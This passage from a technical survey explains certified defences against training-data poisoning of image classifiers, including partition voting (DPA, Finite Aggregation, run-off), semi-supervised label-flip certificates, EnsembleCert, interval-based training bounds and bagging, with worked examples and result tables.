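The bound becomes easier to use when a learner chooses from a finite list of M rules, such as all programs up to a certain length. The following is a derivation from the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues. To label d inputs in every possible way, the list needs at least 2^d different rules, so d is at most log₂ M. If one of the rules is exactly right, Stable Partition and Vote therefore has an error under attack of at most

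42 η log₂ M

This assumes the base learner from the original proof, which is impractical for most tasks. A similar bound, also a derivation, holds for any base learner that returns a rule consistent with all the examples in its partition. A rule with an error above ε fits m random examples with probability at most e^(−εm), so the chance that any such rule fits is at most M × e^(−εm). It follows that the average error of a base model is at most (ln M + 1)/m. With m = 1/(7η) and the factor of six from the voting argument, the error under attack is at most

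42 η (ln M + 1)

The table shows how many of 100,000 training examples an attacker could replace while each bound stays at or below 10%.

| Rules in the list | Largest possible d | Replacements, first bound | Replacements, second bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 26 | 30 |
| 1 million | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| 1 billion | 29 | 8 | 10 |

Making the list a million times longer reduces the tolerable number of replacements only to about a third of its original value. The second bound also works for rules that return text or numbers, because more than two-thirds of the models still give the right answer, which is enough to win the vote no matter how many other answers are possible. However, this bound depends only on the length of the list, and for programs a bound based on the ambiguity of the examples can be more informative.

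If no rule on the list is exactly right, the results of Chornomaz and colleagues give a bound for their randomised learner. Its error exceeds that of the best rule by at most

5√(η ln M) + 4√(ln(2M)/N)

With a million rules, 100,000 examples and ten replacements, this comes to 23 percentage points. If one rule were exactly right, the second bound above would limit the error to 6.2% for the same attack.

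## Certifying when only the labels can be tampered with

Some attackers can change labels but not the examples themselves. A hospital that takes its own retinal scans may pay an outside firm to label them, and a wildlife project may ask volunteers to name the animals in its photographs. Because the defender can trust the images, every base model can learn from all of them, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. This removes most of DPA's accuracy loss on CIFAR-10.

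A defender can break the assumption by accident. Suppose the wildlife project discards photographs whose labels its volunteers disagree on. A dishonest volunteer can then remove a photograph by giving it a false label, so the labels affect which images the models train on. To satisfy the assumption, the project would have to keep every photograph and let only its label vary.

### Semi-Supervised DPA

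Levine and Feizi's method for this threat is Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA). In semi-supervised learning, a model learns from many inputs, only a few of which have labels. In SS-DPA, each base model can use every training image but only the labels in its own partition.

Many semi-supervised methods train on labelled and unlabelled images together, so each of 1,000 base models would have to train on the whole dataset. Levine and Feizi instead chose methods that first learn features from the unlabelled images, a step they had to run only once. For MNIST they used RotNet, by Gidaris and colleagues, which trains a network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB they used SimCLR, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image. On those two datasets, each base model is only a linear classifier on top of the shared features.

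To divide the labels, Levine and Feizi sort the images by their pixel values and assign them to partitions in rotation, the first to partition 1, the second to partition 2 and so on. This is safe because the attacker cannot insert or delete images, and it keeps partition sizes within one of each other.

The certificate uses the same formula as the general theorem, but it counts label flips. Changing a label doesn't change the sorted list or the shared features, so each flip affects one base model and counts as one change rather than two.

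The partitions can't be given equal numbers of examples from every class, because a split that depends on the labels would let one flipped label move other images between partitions, and the certificate would no longer hold. With 3,000 partitions, an MNIST model has only 20 labels, so without this balancing each digit has about a 12% chance of being missing from them.

### Results with shared features

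The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last two columns compare the sorted split with DPA's hash, under which each flipped label also affects only one model.

| Dataset | k | Clean accuracy | Base-model accuracy | Median flips, sorted split | Median flips, hashed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.62% | 80.77% | 485 | 460 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.90% | 57.65% | 645 | 606 |
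| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 90.89% | 89.06% | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 90.33% | 86.25% | 124 | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.02% | 75.83% | 392 | 387 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 97.09% | 96.35% | 25 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 96.76% | 94.96% | 50 | 50 |
| GTSRB | 200 | 96.34% | 91.54% | 99 | 99 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 95.80% | 83.60% | 176 | 174 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of partitions from 50 to 1,000 lowers clean accuracy by less than two percentage points and raises the median certificate from 25 to 392. Ordinary DPA loses almost 26 points over the same range and has no median certificate at 1,000 partitions. With about five labels per class, a linear classifier on shared features is right 76% of the time, compared with 23% for a network trained from scratch on its own 50 images.

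In five of the nine rows, the median is within one flip of k/2, the largest certificate that vote counting allows. The models in these ensembles agree so well that only their number limits the certificate, so a defender should use more partitions. The median was still rising at the largest k that Levine and Feizi tried on each dataset.

On MNIST the gain over ordinary DPA is smaller, and part of it comes from the even split. With 1,200 partitions, shared features with the old hash raise the median from DPA's 448 to 460, and sorting to make the split even raises it to 485, so the even split contributes more than the features. With 3,000 partitions, the features add 97 and the even split adds 39. Sorting did not lower the median in any of the nine settings, and it barely changed clean accuracy.

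The gain from sorting depends on more than partition size. MNIST with 1,200 partitions and CIFAR-10 with 1,000 both have 50 labels per model on average, but sorting raises base accuracy by 2.1 points on MNIST and only 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 models have less to learn from their labels, so they may be less sensitive to having a few more or fewer labels.

On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, using the same random seed for every partition instead of a different one for each raised the median from 645 to 663 but lowered clean accuracy from 93.90% to 91.60%. The individual models were more accurate with the shared seed, which Levine and Feizi say "defies any obvious explanation", but they more often made the same mistakes as each other. On the other two datasets, where only linear classifiers had to be trained, sharing a seed made little difference.

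A defender who suspects that a few images might also be poisoned can keep the hash and take features from a network trained on other, clean data. The same certificate then covers label flips, insertions and deletions. The hash reduces accuracy only slightly, but the effect of using outside features would depend on how well they suit the task.

### Images with several labels

The theorem assumes that no image appears twice. If two identical images have different labels, flipping one label might cause a program that sorts by pixels and then by label to swap the images, which would change two partitions.

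Levine and Feizi's code checks that there are no repeated images. For datasets with repeats, they propose treating all copies of an image as one item with a set of labels. All of its labels then belong to one partition, and any change to them counts as one flip. This suits crowdsourced labelling, because an attacker who changes all five volunteers' answers for one photograph still affects only one model. But an attacker who controls one volunteer can affect a different model with each photograph that volunteer labelled, so a small certificate offers little protection if the volunteer labelled many.

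Preprocessing can create duplicates, because two different photographs could become identical when shrunk. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the GTSRB traffic-sign images at their original sizes, adding black borders to the smaller ones.

### Comparison with randomised labels

The earlier method of Rosenfeld and colleagues takes the majority vote of linear classifiers trained on randomly flipped labels. Levine and Feizi report that it certifies CIFAR-10 images against a median of 175 label flips, compared with 392 for SS-DPA. Both methods used SimCLR features and linear classifiers, so better features are unlikely to explain the difference. On MNIST, the earlier method had a clean accuracy below 60% and could not certify most images against 200 flips.

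SS-DPA's medians are still small as a share of the training set, at 1.1% for MNIST, 0.8% for CIFAR-10 and 0.4% for GTSRB. They are larger as a share of a single class, which matters if the attacker wants to disguise one kind of object. The 176 flips on GTSRB are about a fifth of the images of an average traffic sign, and the 392 on CIFAR-10 are about 8% of a class.

### One label per model

For the simpler task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, Levine and Feizi split the labels as finely as possible, giving each of 13,007 base models a single label. The ensemble classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and every prediction withstood 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues had reported 94.5% clean accuracy on this task and certificates for up to 2,000 flips, with certified accuracy below 70%.

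A model with one label can work because clustering has already separated the digits. Before using any labels, Levine and Feizi divided the training images into two groups with 2-means clustering, which finds two centres and assigns each image to the nearer one. The groups closely matched the two digits, so the label was needed only to identify which group was the ones and which the sevens.

Each base model has one labelled image. If the test image falls in the same group as that image, the model gives it the same label, and otherwise it gives the opposite label. In effect, each model votes on which label each group gets. The result of the vote applies to every test image, so they all have the same certificate.

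With 13,007 votes, a certificate of 5,952 means that 12,456 models supported the winning names and 551 opposed them. After 5,952 flips, the original names would still win by 6,504 to 6,503. One more flip would swap the names, and the ensemble would then be wrong on 95.5% of images.

Such a large certificate therefore requires a task in which the images alone almost determine the classes. Labels, whether flipped or correct, don't affect the boundary between the two groups, so accuracy is limited by how well those groups match the classes. Comparing pixels is unlikely to separate photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, so a defender would first need features that group them well.

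### EnsembleCert and the cheapest way to overturn a vote

Each of those 13,007 models has only one label, so flipping it does reverse the model's vote. A model with 1,000 labels is usually much harder to change, but SS-DPA, like DPA, assumes that one change is enough. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation for each model. Its method, EnsembleCert, first finds how many flips it takes to change each model's vote, then finds the fewest flips that overturn the ensemble's result.

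Suppose four models vote "cat" and one votes "dog", and there are no other classes. The four cat models would need 3, 4, 6 and 9 label flips in their own partitions before they voted "dog". The attacker has to change two of them to turn a 4–1 vote into a 2–3 vote, which takes at least 3 + 4 = 7 flips, so the prediction withstands six. SS-DPA's formula gives (4 − 1)/2, rounded down, which certifies the prediction against one flip.

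With more classes, the attacker has more options. Suppose the first and second "cat" models would each change to "fox" after two flips, while changing them to "dog" still takes three and four flips respectively. The attacker can spend three flips to turn the first model to "dog" and two to turn the second to "fox". The vote is now two for "cat", two for "dog" and one for "fox". If "dog" wins ties against "cat", these five flips change the prediction, so the certificate can be at most four.

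To find the cheapest attack in general, the defender can write the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. Let f(i, c) be the fewest flips that make model i vote for class c, with f(i, c) = 0 for the class it already votes for. Let v(i, c) be 1 if model i votes for c after the attack and 0 otherwise. For each rival class, the defender minimises

Σ f(i, c) × v(i, c), summed over all models i and classes c

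under the conditions that every model casts one vote and the rival wins. The certificate is one less than the smallest total for any rival.

Checking every combination is infeasible, since 50 models and ten classes allow 10⁵⁰ combinations of votes. The longer paper, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, proves that the problem is equivalent to a much easier one, in which the rival has to overtake only the current winner. If a third class comes out on top, the attacker has still changed the prediction, and the total for that class is no higher than the rival's. The smallest total over all rivals is therefore the same in both problems.

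Only a few choices per model then matter:

- A model that votes for the winner can stay as it is, switch to the rival or switch to whichever class is cheapest. Switching to the rival narrows the gap by two votes, and switching to a third class narrows it by one.
- A model that votes for a third class can stay or switch to the rival, which narrows the gap by one.
- A model that already votes for the rival stays as it is.

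This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items with different weights and values. The defender goes through the models one at a time and keeps a table of the fewest label changes needed to narrow the gap by one vote, two votes and so on. For each rival, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of models, so the computation is practical even with hundreds of models.

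EnsembleCert never gives a smaller certificate than SS-DPA for the same ensemble, because SS-DPA's formula amounts to setting every nonzero cost to one. EnsembleCert's certificate can also exceed k/2, the upper limit for certificates based only on the votes. Lower bounds on the costs are enough for a valid certificate, though it may be smaller than the exact costs would give. For example, if the defender knows only that a model withstands at least four flips, they can use five as its cost.

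### Bounding the training process

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents Abstract Gradient Training, a method that certifies a single network without splitting the data. It follows the effect of poison through training by tracking, for every parameter, an interval that contains all the values that training could produce under any allowed attack.

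Networks usually learn in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates the gradient for each one (how fast the error rises or falls as each parameter changes), and moves the parameters against the average gradient. Suppose a parameter starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the four examples in a batch have gradients of −1, −1, −2 and 0. The average is −1, so the parameter moves to 0.1. If flipping one label could change that example's gradient by up to 2 in either direction, the average could be anywhere from −1.5 to −0.5, and the parameter could end up between 0.05 and 0.15.

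At the next step, the method has to account for both new poison and every parameter value in the interval, so the interval usually widens. After training, it calculates the lowest and highest possible score for each class. If the lowest score for the predicted class is above the highest score for every other class, no allowed attack can change the prediction.

The intervals are always valid, but they can be far too wide. The method chooses the most harmful examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must choose one set for all of them. It also allows the full number of poisoned examples in every batch. The excess width builds up over successive steps and grows quickly in deep networks, so useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

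In later work, Sosnin and colleagues measured how much tighter the intervals could be. They trained a ten-parameter classifier on 128 points and allowed one flipped label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds and gave parameter ranges with a total width of 339.7. An exact optimisation of the whole training process took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.3. When they tried all 128 possible flips, at least one flip reached each exact limit. Such an optimisation quickly becomes impractical for larger networks.

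The intervals are especially loose for tasks with many classes. On MNIST, with each image reduced to 32 numbers, the method beat Rosenfeld and colleagues' for small numbers of flips but never beat SS-DPA with 3,000 models. The method was much faster, taking a few seconds. Sosnin and colleagues estimate that SS-DPA takes about 20 hours to train, based on 0.4 minutes per model. But Levine and Feizi report 0.16 minutes per model, which comes to about eight hours on one processor, plus the time to learn the features.

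Abstract Gradient Training is more useful for two-class tasks and for predicting numbers. Sosnin and colleagues took a network that separates normal from diseased retinal scans and fine-tuned it with scans that included a disease it had not seen before. Each batch of 6,000 scans included 3,000 of the new disease. As long as fewer than about 600 of those 3,000 labels could be wrong, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's, so fine-tuning would help even under the worst attack.

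### ScaLabelCert

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found these intervals too loose for most of their experiments. An earlier exact method, LabelCert, could handle only a few hundred training examples. They therefore developed ScaLabelCert, which quickly calculates how many labels an attacker must change to alter a prediction, for one kind of learner, an infinitely wide neural network.

Nobody can build an infinitely wide network, but mathematicians know how one would behave. As the layers get wider, a network's predictions approach those of a kernel method, which compares a new input with every training example. This comparison, the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly learning from one example would affect the network's output on another. With one common training objective, the infinitely wide network is equivalent to a support vector machine (SVM). This classifier adds up the training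 labels, each +1 or −1, weighting each label by its example's importance and similarity to the input.

The difficult part is each training example's importance, because an SVM normally chooses these weights using all the labels, so a single flip can change every weight. However, an SVM has a setting, C, that limits how large each weight can be. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that if C is small enough, every weight reaches the limit whatever the labels are. C is small enough when, for every training example, the absolute values of its similarities to all the training examples add up to no more than 1/C.

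The prediction is then a weighted vote of the training labels, and the attacker's best strategy is to start by flipping the labels that add most to the current answer's score. Suppose six training examples contribute 4, 3, 3, 2, −1 and −2 to that score, for a total of 9. Flipping the first label turns 4 into −4 and lowers the total to 1, and flipping the second lowers it to −5. The attacker therefore needs two flips to change the answer.

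The same procedure works for kernel regression, which corresponds to training an infinitely wide network to minimise squared error. Its weights depend on the images and a regularisation setting, but not on the labels. With several classes, ScaLabelCert can calculate exactly how many label flips it takes to change an unsplit model's answer. EnsembleCert requires knowing how many flips it takes to change an answer to each particular class. This is much harder to calculate exactly, so ScaLabelCert calculates lower and upper bounds instead. The resulting lower and upper bounds on the ensemble's certificate were nearly identical in most of the experiments.

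### Ten partitions against a thousand

With kernel regression and strong regularisation on CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert's median was 219 flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. The difference was much larger on MNIST, where the median was 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that defenders may not need to split the data into so many partitions.

The comparison holds the type of base learner fixed. SS-DPA with 1,000 linear classifiers has a higher median of 392 on CIFAR-10, and both experiments used the same SimCLR features. It is higher even though the definitions favour EnsembleCert, whose median covers only correctly classified images, while Levine and Feizi's covers the whole test set. The 1,000 linear classifiers are therefore still the better choice for a defender who only wants the largest median certificate against label flips on CIFAR-10.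 Ten partitions are attractive if training and running 1,000 models takes too much compute.

The advantage of fewer partitions also depends on the base learner. With weak regularisation, a few label flips could change even a model trained on a large partition, and the median on CIFAR-10 rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions. The trend reversed as regularisation increased. With SVMs on CIFAR-10, the median stayed roughly constant until the partitions became so small that EnsembleCert and SS-DPA gave the same certificates.

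Voting in two stages can reduce the number of labels an attacker has to flip. Suppose 1,001 labels all support the same answer. If a single model takes their majority, the attacker has to flip 501. If eleven models each take the majority of 91 labels, 46 flips change one model and six models form a majority, so 276 flips are enough. With 1,001 models of one label each, the attacker again needs 501. Elections by district have the same weakness, since a party can win most of the seats with little more than a quarter of the votes.

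Experiments with unsplit models are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, a single SVM still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas SS-DPA with 1,000 models cannot certify anything beyond 500 flips, however well the models agree. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found the single SVM more robust than any ensemble of the same classifiers. For the ones and sevens, unsplit kernel regression still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at an attack size where the best ensemble had none.

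All these results are for infinitely wide networks. A real network gets closer to the kernel method as its layers get wider, but the certificate is exact only in the limit. A defender can avoid this problem by using the kernel method as the classifier. The defender loses little by doing this on CIFAR-10, because the infinitely wide network had one hidden layer with no nonlinear step and relied on SimCLR for its features. The small value of C can also reduce accuracy, although cross-validation on CIFAR-10 showed that accuracy remained "competitive".

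Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested EnsembleCert with finite-width networks, using Abstract Gradient Training to calculate how many label flips each model could provably withstand. They raised the number of flips one at a time until the method's intervals could no longer guarantee the model's answer. Certified accuracy was substantially higher than with SS-DPA's formula on the same ensemble. But the networks were linear classifiers on SimCLR features, and the team tested only a few partitions on CIFAR-10 because repeating the calculation was slow. The results therefore do not show whether deep networks would benefit as much.

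EnsembleCert is also slower than counting votes. With SVMs on CIFAR-10, it took about 5 seconds per image with 50 partitions and just under two minutes with 500. At 5 seconds each, certifying the 10,000 test images takes about 14 hours. A defender could save time by counting votes first and running EnsembleCert only on predictions whose certificates are too small.

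## Getting a larger certificate by sharing data or changing the vote

EnsembleCert gets larger certificates by analysing how each base model responds to changed labels, but *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* ends by calling for better ways to do this for networks of ordinary width. The methods below treat the base models as black boxes, as DPA does, and also cover inserted and deleted examples. They change which models train on an example, how the models vote, or how many predictions one certificate covers.

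### Finite Aggregation

DPA's formula assumes that every poisoned example reaches a model that voted for the winning class. Wang, Levine and Feizi introduced Finite Aggregation in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. It gives each example to a fixed group of models rather than to one. The attacker can choose the group but not its members, and some of those models may already vote for another class.

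1. **Split.** A hash assigns each example to one of kd buckets, where d is a whole number that the defender chooses.
2. **Spread.** Each bucket goes to d of kd training subsets, and each subset receives d buckets. The destinations depend only on the bucket's number.
3. **Vote.** One model trains on each subset, and the class with the most votes wins.

For the second step, the program picks d offsets once, using a fixed random seed. If the offsets are 0, 7 and 30, bucket 5 goes to subsets 5, 12 and 35. The numbering wraps around at the end of the list.

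With k = 50 and d = 32, there are 1,600 models. Each trains on 32 buckets, or about 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and each image reaches 32 models, or 2% of the votes. The number of images per model and the share of votes each image reaches are the same as in DPA with 50 partitions.

The certificate depends on how much damage each bucket could do. For a given rival class, a model that votes for the winner adds two to the damage of every bucket it trains on, because the winner can lose a vote and the rival can gain one. A model that votes for a third class adds one, and a model that already votes for the rival adds nothing. The theorem guarantees the prediction against r insertions and deletions if, for every rival c',

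(sum of the r largest bucket damages) ≤ n_c(x) − n_c'(x) − 1(c' < c)

Here n_c(x) and n_c'(x) count the votes of all kd models. The certificate is the largest r that satisfies this condition.

The proof follows DPA's closely. An attacker who changes r examples can affect at most r buckets, and only the votes of models trained on those buckets can change. If two of the buckets share a model, the sum counts that model twice, so the bound is looser but still valid. With d = 1, the largest damage is two, as in DPA.

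The paper illustrates the gain with a photograph of a cat. DPA has six models, and Finite Aggregation with d = 2 has twelve. Each bucket goes to two neighbouring models, and in this example no two neighbours both vote for "cat".

| | Cat | Dog | Deer | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, clean data | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPA, one poisoned example | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Finite Aggregation, clean data | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
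| Finite Aggregation, one poisoned example | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

One poisoned example produces a tie in DPA, so "dog" wins if it has the smaller class number. In Finite Aggregation, the example can turn one vote for "cat" and one for "deer" into votes for "dog". This reduces the lead of "cat" over "dog" from four votes to one, so "cat" still wins. A second poisoned example could reduce the lead by three more votes, so the certificate is 1 whichever class wins ties.

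The gain disappears if the attacker can find enough buckets whose models all vote for the winner. When all kd models agree, poisoning one bucket can cut the winner's lead by 2d votes, and the certificate is about k/2, as in DPA. Finite Aggregation therefore helps most on inputs where the models disagree, which tend to have small certificates anyway.

### What the extra models bring

The table gives certified accuracy, which the paper calls "certified fraction". The largest gain on each dataset is 3.05 percentage points for MNIST, 3.87 for CIFAR-10 (in the first CIFAR-10 row) and 4.77 for GTSRB.

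| Dataset | k | d | Attack size | DPA | Finite Aggregation | Clean accuracy, DPA / Finite Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 32 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% | 95.75% / 95.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 32 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% | 70.15% / 70.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 32 | 20 | 19.36% | 19.93% | 70.15% / 70.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 16 | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% | 55.84% / 55.90% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 32 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% | 55.56% / 55.35% |

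Clean accuracy barely changes because each model trains on as much data as before. The gain on CIFAR-10 with k = 50 almost disappears at attack size 20, where only predictions with nearly unanimous votes have large enough certificates. On MNIST, Finite Aggregation with d = 32 is slightly worse than DPA at attack size 500 (31.09% compared with 32.42%).

The paper also applied DPA's assumption of maximum damage to the same votes, to separate the effect of the theorem from that of the extra models. With d = 32, the new bound gave larger certificates for 58% of MNIST test images, by about 18 changes on average. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, it gave larger certificates for 38% of images, usually by only one change.

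The method requires training and storing d times as many models and running them all on every input. For MNIST with d = 32, this is 38,400 models. A smaller d may bring no benefit. On GTSRB with k = 50, certified accuracy at attack size 15 was 0.81 points lower than DPA's with d = 8 and 0.37 points lower with d = 16, but 2.18 points higher with d = 32.

Sosnin and colleagues see computation as a major weakness of voting defences, which may require training, storing and running thousands of models. Voting may also require thousands of times as much data as a single classifier. Finite Aggregation requires even more computation, but no more data.

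### A second round of voting

In a plain vote, models that vote for neither of the two classes with the most votes have no influence on which of those two wins. *Run-Off Election* adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, and the winner of this round is the prediction. The models can do this because a neural network scores every class, not only the one it votes for in the first round.

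In the earlier example with 30 votes for 3, 12 for 5 and 8 for 1, a plain vote gives a certificate of 9. With a run-off, the second round is between 3 and 5. If six of the eight models that voted for 1 score 3 above 5, then 3 wins by 36 to 14, a lead of 22 votes instead of 18.

The larger lead does not settle the certificate, because an attacker can defeat the 3 in two ways.

- **In the first round.** Two other classes overtake the 3, so it never reaches the second round.
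- **In the second round.** A rival reaches the second round and beats the 3 there. The rival can be the 5, which has already qualified, or another class that first has to overtake the 5.

To overtake the leading class in a single contest, the attacker has to change as many models as half the gap, rounded up. The gap is the lead in votes, plus one if the leading class wins ties. In the second round, class 3 leads class 5 by 22 votes and wins ties, so the gap is 23 and the attacker has to change 12 models.

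Overtaking the 3 with two classes at once is harder to calculate, because each changed vote can go to only one of them. Moving a vote from the 3 to one class narrows that class's gap by two and the other's by one. If the gaps are i and j, the smallest number of changes D satisfies

D(i, j) = 1 + min( D(i − 1, j − 2), D(i − 2, j − 1) )

until one of the gaps is 1 or less, when D is half of the larger gap, rounded up. A program can fill in a table of these values once and look them up for every input. For the 5 and the 1, the gaps are 19 and 22, and the attacker needs 14 changes.

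To win, a class other than the 3 or the 5 has to overtake the 5 in the first round and beat the 3 in the second. One poisoned model can help with both, so the theorem uses the larger of the two numbers of changes required rather than their sum. Suppose that, for each class other than the 5, at least 39 models score the 3 above it. The 1 needs two changes to overtake the 5 but 14 to beat the 3.

| The attacker's plan | Changes needed |
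|---|---|
| The 5 and the 1 both overtake the 3 in the first round | 14 |
| The 5 beats the 3 in the second round | 12 |
| The 1 overtakes the 5, then beats the 3 | 14 |

The cheapest plan takes 12 changes, so the certificate is 11, compared with 9 for a plain vote.

A second round can also shrink a certificate. Suppose instead that ten of the twelve models that voted for 5 score 1 above 3. If the attacker moves seven votes from 3 to 1, the first round ends with 23 votes for 3, 15 for 1 and 12 for 5. The second round is between 3 and 1 and ends 25 to 25, so 1 wins on the tie rule. The certificate is only 6. A plain vote would still have chosen 3 after these changes.

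### Gains without extra training

The second round enlarges certificates on average. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50. In the last two rows, each partition has several models trained with different random seeds, and their averaged scores give the partition one vote.

| Method | Models | Size 5 | Size 10 | Size 15 | Size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
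| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 36.04% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| 16 seeds per partition, with run-off | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
| 32 seeds per partition, with run-off | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

With the same 50 models as DPA, the run-off adds about two percentage points at each attack size. Finite Aggregation, which uses 32 times as many models, does better against small attacks, but the run-off matches it at size 15 and does better at size 20. With k = 250, training for DPA with a run-off took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

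The gains from the run-off are much larger than the variation between training runs. Over 16 runs at attack size 10, certified accuracy averaged 46.45% for DPA and 49.14% with the run-off, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for each. On the other datasets, the largest gains over DPA were 4.73 points on MNIST and 4.02 on GTSRB.

The paper's largest reported improvement, nearly 28 points over Finite Aggregation at attack size 20, comes from the last row of the table. Almost all of it is due to the additional seeds, since these models reach 46.95% with a plain vote. Oddly, doubling the seeds from 16 to 32 adds 20 points on CIFAR-10 with the run-off, but less than half a point on GTSRB with the same number of partitions and attack size. A defender should check that the jump can be reproduced before committing to 1,600 models. In the paper's other settings, the gain over Finite Aggregation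 was at most about 14 points.

The run-off slightly lowers clean accuracy, because models that misclassify an input help decide between the two leading classes. It also needs each model's scores, not just its vote. With only two classes, the run-off changes nothing, since every model has already chosen between them.

A defender can combine the run-off with Finite Aggregation, but has to calculate the damage that poisoning each bucket can do. To get a lower bound on the number of poisoned samples needed for two classes to overtake the winner, the defender adds together the winner's vote leads over those classes. Changing a model's vote can reduce this total by three if the model voted for the winner, and by one if it voted for a fourth class. The defender also calculates a bound for each of the two classes overtaking the winner alone, and uses the largest of the three bounds.

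### Random subsets

DPA and Finite Aggregation rely on hashing, but random sampling can also give a certificate. Jia, Cao and Gong proved this for ordinary bagging in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), at about the same time as Levine and Feizi published DPA. Let s be the number of examples in each model's random sample and N the number in the training set.

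Their theorem describes an ideal classifier that considers every possible sample. Let p₁ be the probability that a model trained on a random sample votes for the winning class, and p₂ the probability that it votes for the runner-up. If an attacker alters r examples, a random sample avoids all of them with probability (1 − r/N)^s. In the worst case, every sample that contains an altered example switches from the winner to the runner-up. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the prediction is therefore safe if

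2 × [ 1 − (1 − r/N)^s ] < p₁ − p₂

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, each model in bagging trains on 500, and the winning class leads by 40 percentage points. The prediction then withstands 22 altered images. DPA with 100 partitions of 500 images and the same lead would have a certificate of 20, which covers only 10 altered images because DPA counts each alteration as two changes, whereas bagging counts it as one.

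The theorem gives larger certificates when the attacker has fewer options. In the same example, the prediction withstands 33 insertions if the attacker can only insert images, or 51 deletions if they can only delete them. Inserted images go into random samples, so the attacker cannot direct them to models that support the winner.

Jia and colleagues report that bagging, with 1,000 models trained on 100 digits each, has 91.1% certified accuracy on MNIST against 100 arbitrary changes. DPA with 1,200 partitions reaches 92.11% at attack size 100, but altering 100 digits counts as an attack of size 200, where its certified accuracy is 86.45%. Bagging therefore looks better against altered examples, although the two experiments used different networks and different amounts of data per model.

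On CIFAR-10, *Improved Certified Defenses* reports over 46% for DPA with 10 poisoned examples and about 34% with 20, compared with less than 40% and 25% for random subsets. This comparison applies when the attacker inserts images. If the attacker alters 10 images instead, DPA's figure drops to about 34%, and it may no longer do better than random subsets.

Bagging's certificate also holds for a base learner that makes random choices, so the defender doesn't have to make training repeatable.

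### The cost of estimating the vote

The defender cannot train a model on every possible sample, so they train a limited number of models and estimate p₁ and p₂ from the votes. To allow for sampling error, they use a low estimate of p₁ and a high estimate of p₂. Jia and colleagues set these margins so that the chance of even one wrong certificate among 10,000 test images is at most 0.1%. The classifier abstains if the low estimate of p₁ is not above the high estimate of p₂.

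The low estimate of p₁ can be well below the winner's share of the vote. With ten classes and this failure probability, it is 98.2% for a unanimous vote of 1,000 models and 69.2% for a unanimous vote of 50. If 600 of 1,000 models support the winner, it is about 51%.

This loss is much larger than the defender's gain from drawing subsets at random. In Levine and Feizi's earlier comparison, random subsets lowered the share of models that 200 flipped labels could reach only from 16.7% to 15.4%. The winner's lead must be at least twice this share, so the required lead falls from about 33% to 31%. With disjoint subsets, the defender can count the votes exactly.

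The 0.1% total chance of error applies to a fixed set of 10,000 images. To keep it constant as new inputs arrive, the defender would have to use ever wider margins or train more models.

Finite Aggregation lies between the two approaches. As d grows, it becomes more like an ensemble in which every subset includes each example independently with probability 1/k. Unlike bagging, it uses a fixed number of subsets and counts their votes exactly, so its certificates are never wrong.

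### Hash-based bagging

A certificate for bagging describes the average over all possible samples. An attacker who knows which samples the defender has drawn can do more damage by altering the examples that occur in the most samples. Chen and colleagues calculated the worst case for 50 models on Fashion-MNIST. Five changes removed every guarantee from ordinary bagging. Assigning the images by hash instead kept certified accuracy at 86.35%.

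Hash bagging lets the defender choose the number of models and the size of their training subsets separately. One hash function divides the data into disjoint subsets of the chosen size. If the defender wants more models, each additional hash function divides the same data again. One inserted example then reaches one model for each hash function. With only one hash function and all of its subsets in use, hash bagging is the same as DPA.

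Adding hash functions does not enlarge the guarantee. On Fashion-MNIST, robustness increased with the number of models until the subsets together contained each image once, then declined slightly. An attacker can search for an example that every hash function sends to a model that votes for the winning class. The attacker cannot do this in Finite Aggregation, because a single hash chooses the bucket, which determines the whole group of models.

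### Certifying many predictions at once

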